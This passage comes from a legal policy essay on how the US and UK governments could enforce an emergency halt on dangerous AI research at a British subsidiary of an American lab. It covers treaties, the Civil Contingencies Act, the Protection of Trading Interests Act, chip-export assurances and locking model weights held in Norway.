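The threat works best on the parent company, because the London directors may earn nothing from the American market and personally face British penalties if they break a British order. Meta decided to give up Manus after the Chinese order, but no American order required it to keep the company, so the case is not a counterexample.

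### Agreements made before an emergency

Governments can avoid most of these conflicts by changing their own laws before companies have to choose which country's law to obey. FATCA, a US tax law passed in 2010, required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans or lose 30 per cent of certain American income. Many banks could not report without breaking privacy laws at home, so the United States made agreements with other governments, beginning with the UK in 2012. Under the usual version, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which passes the data to the American one. The bank then has to obey only its own country's law. More than 100 jurisdictions now have such agreements.

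The US-UK data agreement under the CLOUD Act, in force since October 2022, is another model. It lets investigators in one country send certain orders for evidence directly to a communications company in the other, because both governments removed the legal barriers in advance. A treaty on AI halts could require Britain to issue its own order within 24 hours of an American request, provided the evidence met an agreed standard. Each government would probably insist on a right to refuse. The United States would also have to accept British requests to stop laboratories in California, which may be the hardest part for Congress.

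Without a treaty, the home state can still ask the host to issue a parallel order. The host is most likely to agree when both governments fear the same danger. Li describes a German judgment of December 1960 that treated contracts as void because they broke the American embargo on the Eastern bloc. The judges reasoned that the embargo protected the whole Western world, including West Germany. In 2014, when Germany had no such shared interest, a Hamburg court made an insurer pay for damage to Iranian goods, even though the insurer had become part of an American group and the payment would break American sanctions. An American government that wants British help would therefore have a better chance if it shared its evidence about the model early and presented the danger as a British one too.

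Governments have also begun to write promises into deals for data centres. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024, the two companies gave binding security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. That September, the US Commerce Department created a programme under which approved foreign data centres can receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Operators must accept on-site reviews, and the department also seeks assurances from the host government.

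As publicly described, these arrangements cover the theft and diversion of technology, not a halt on research. But in a similar deal, the host could promise not to obstruct an order to lock the weights, and to admit joint inspectors within a day. The United States could enforce the promise by withholding the next delivery of chips, which would give it strong leverage over a data centre under construction but much less over one that already had all the chips it needed.

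### The UK subsidiary with British support

If British ministers have seen the American evidence and agree that the model is dangerous, they could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These regulations can prohibit specified activities if an emergency threatens serious harm in the UK, such as loss of life. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days, so ministers would have to make them three times to cover the 90-day halt.

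A British order would bind all 200 staff, so the 160 who have no personal link to the United States would have to stop along with the Americans. The directors could follow the parent's instructions without worrying about British law, and a customer would find it difficult to sue the subsidiary for obeying its own government. British officials could enter the laboratory and bring American experts with them.

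The regulations could also require the London managers to lock the Norwegian copy remotely. If they refused, Norway would have to act, so the two governments should contact the Norwegian government on the first day. The main weakness is that emergency regulations cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison. Someone determined to continue the research might accept that risk, but a whole laboratory would struggle to work with the police in the building.

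### The UK subsidiary with British opposition

Britain might resist the order if it is paying for the research and thinks the American government is exaggerating the danger. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid businesses in the UK to comply with foreign trade measures that damage British trading interests. In August 1982, during the pipeline dispute, ministers used it to direct four companies, including American-owned ones, to ignore the American ban. The Act covers measures that regulate international trade, which fits an export control on model weights better than a ban on experiments inside one building. The subsidiary might therefore challenge a direction to ignore such a ban, but ministers could ask Parliament for a new law.

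Once a valid direction was in force, the parent could no longer stop the research by written resolution. The direction would prohibit the directors, and any replacements, from stopping it to comply with the American order. An English court would be less likely to appoint an administrator as in *Fruehauf*, because a wholly owned subsidiary has no minority shareholders to protect. Nor would it need to, since the direction would already bind whoever ran the company.

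The parent could still stop helping from the United States and refuse to release any key it held. The 1980 Act covers people who carry on a business, so it would probably not force the 40 Americans to keep working. The research would then continue only if the other 160 had a usable copy in Norway, and it would be slower. If the servers needed hourly permission from the parent, the work would stop despite the British direction.

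If the American statute imposed strict liability, the parent could still owe the full $900 million for research it couldn't prevent, unless a court accepted the defence of foreign compulsion. Congress could avoid this with an exception for conduct that host-country law requires, like the one in Title VII. For an order to halt research, the exception should excuse the parent only for failing to stop the research in London. The parent should still have to cut off help from the United States.

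On the first morning, British ministers may well still be undecided. Until they act, the 1980 Act does not prevent a British company from following its shareholder's instructions, and the parent can have the Norwegian copy locked before British officials draft a direction. The American government would be tempted to act before explaining itself to Britain. Britain would resent that, and the United States would still need British help to check that the laboratory had no other copies.
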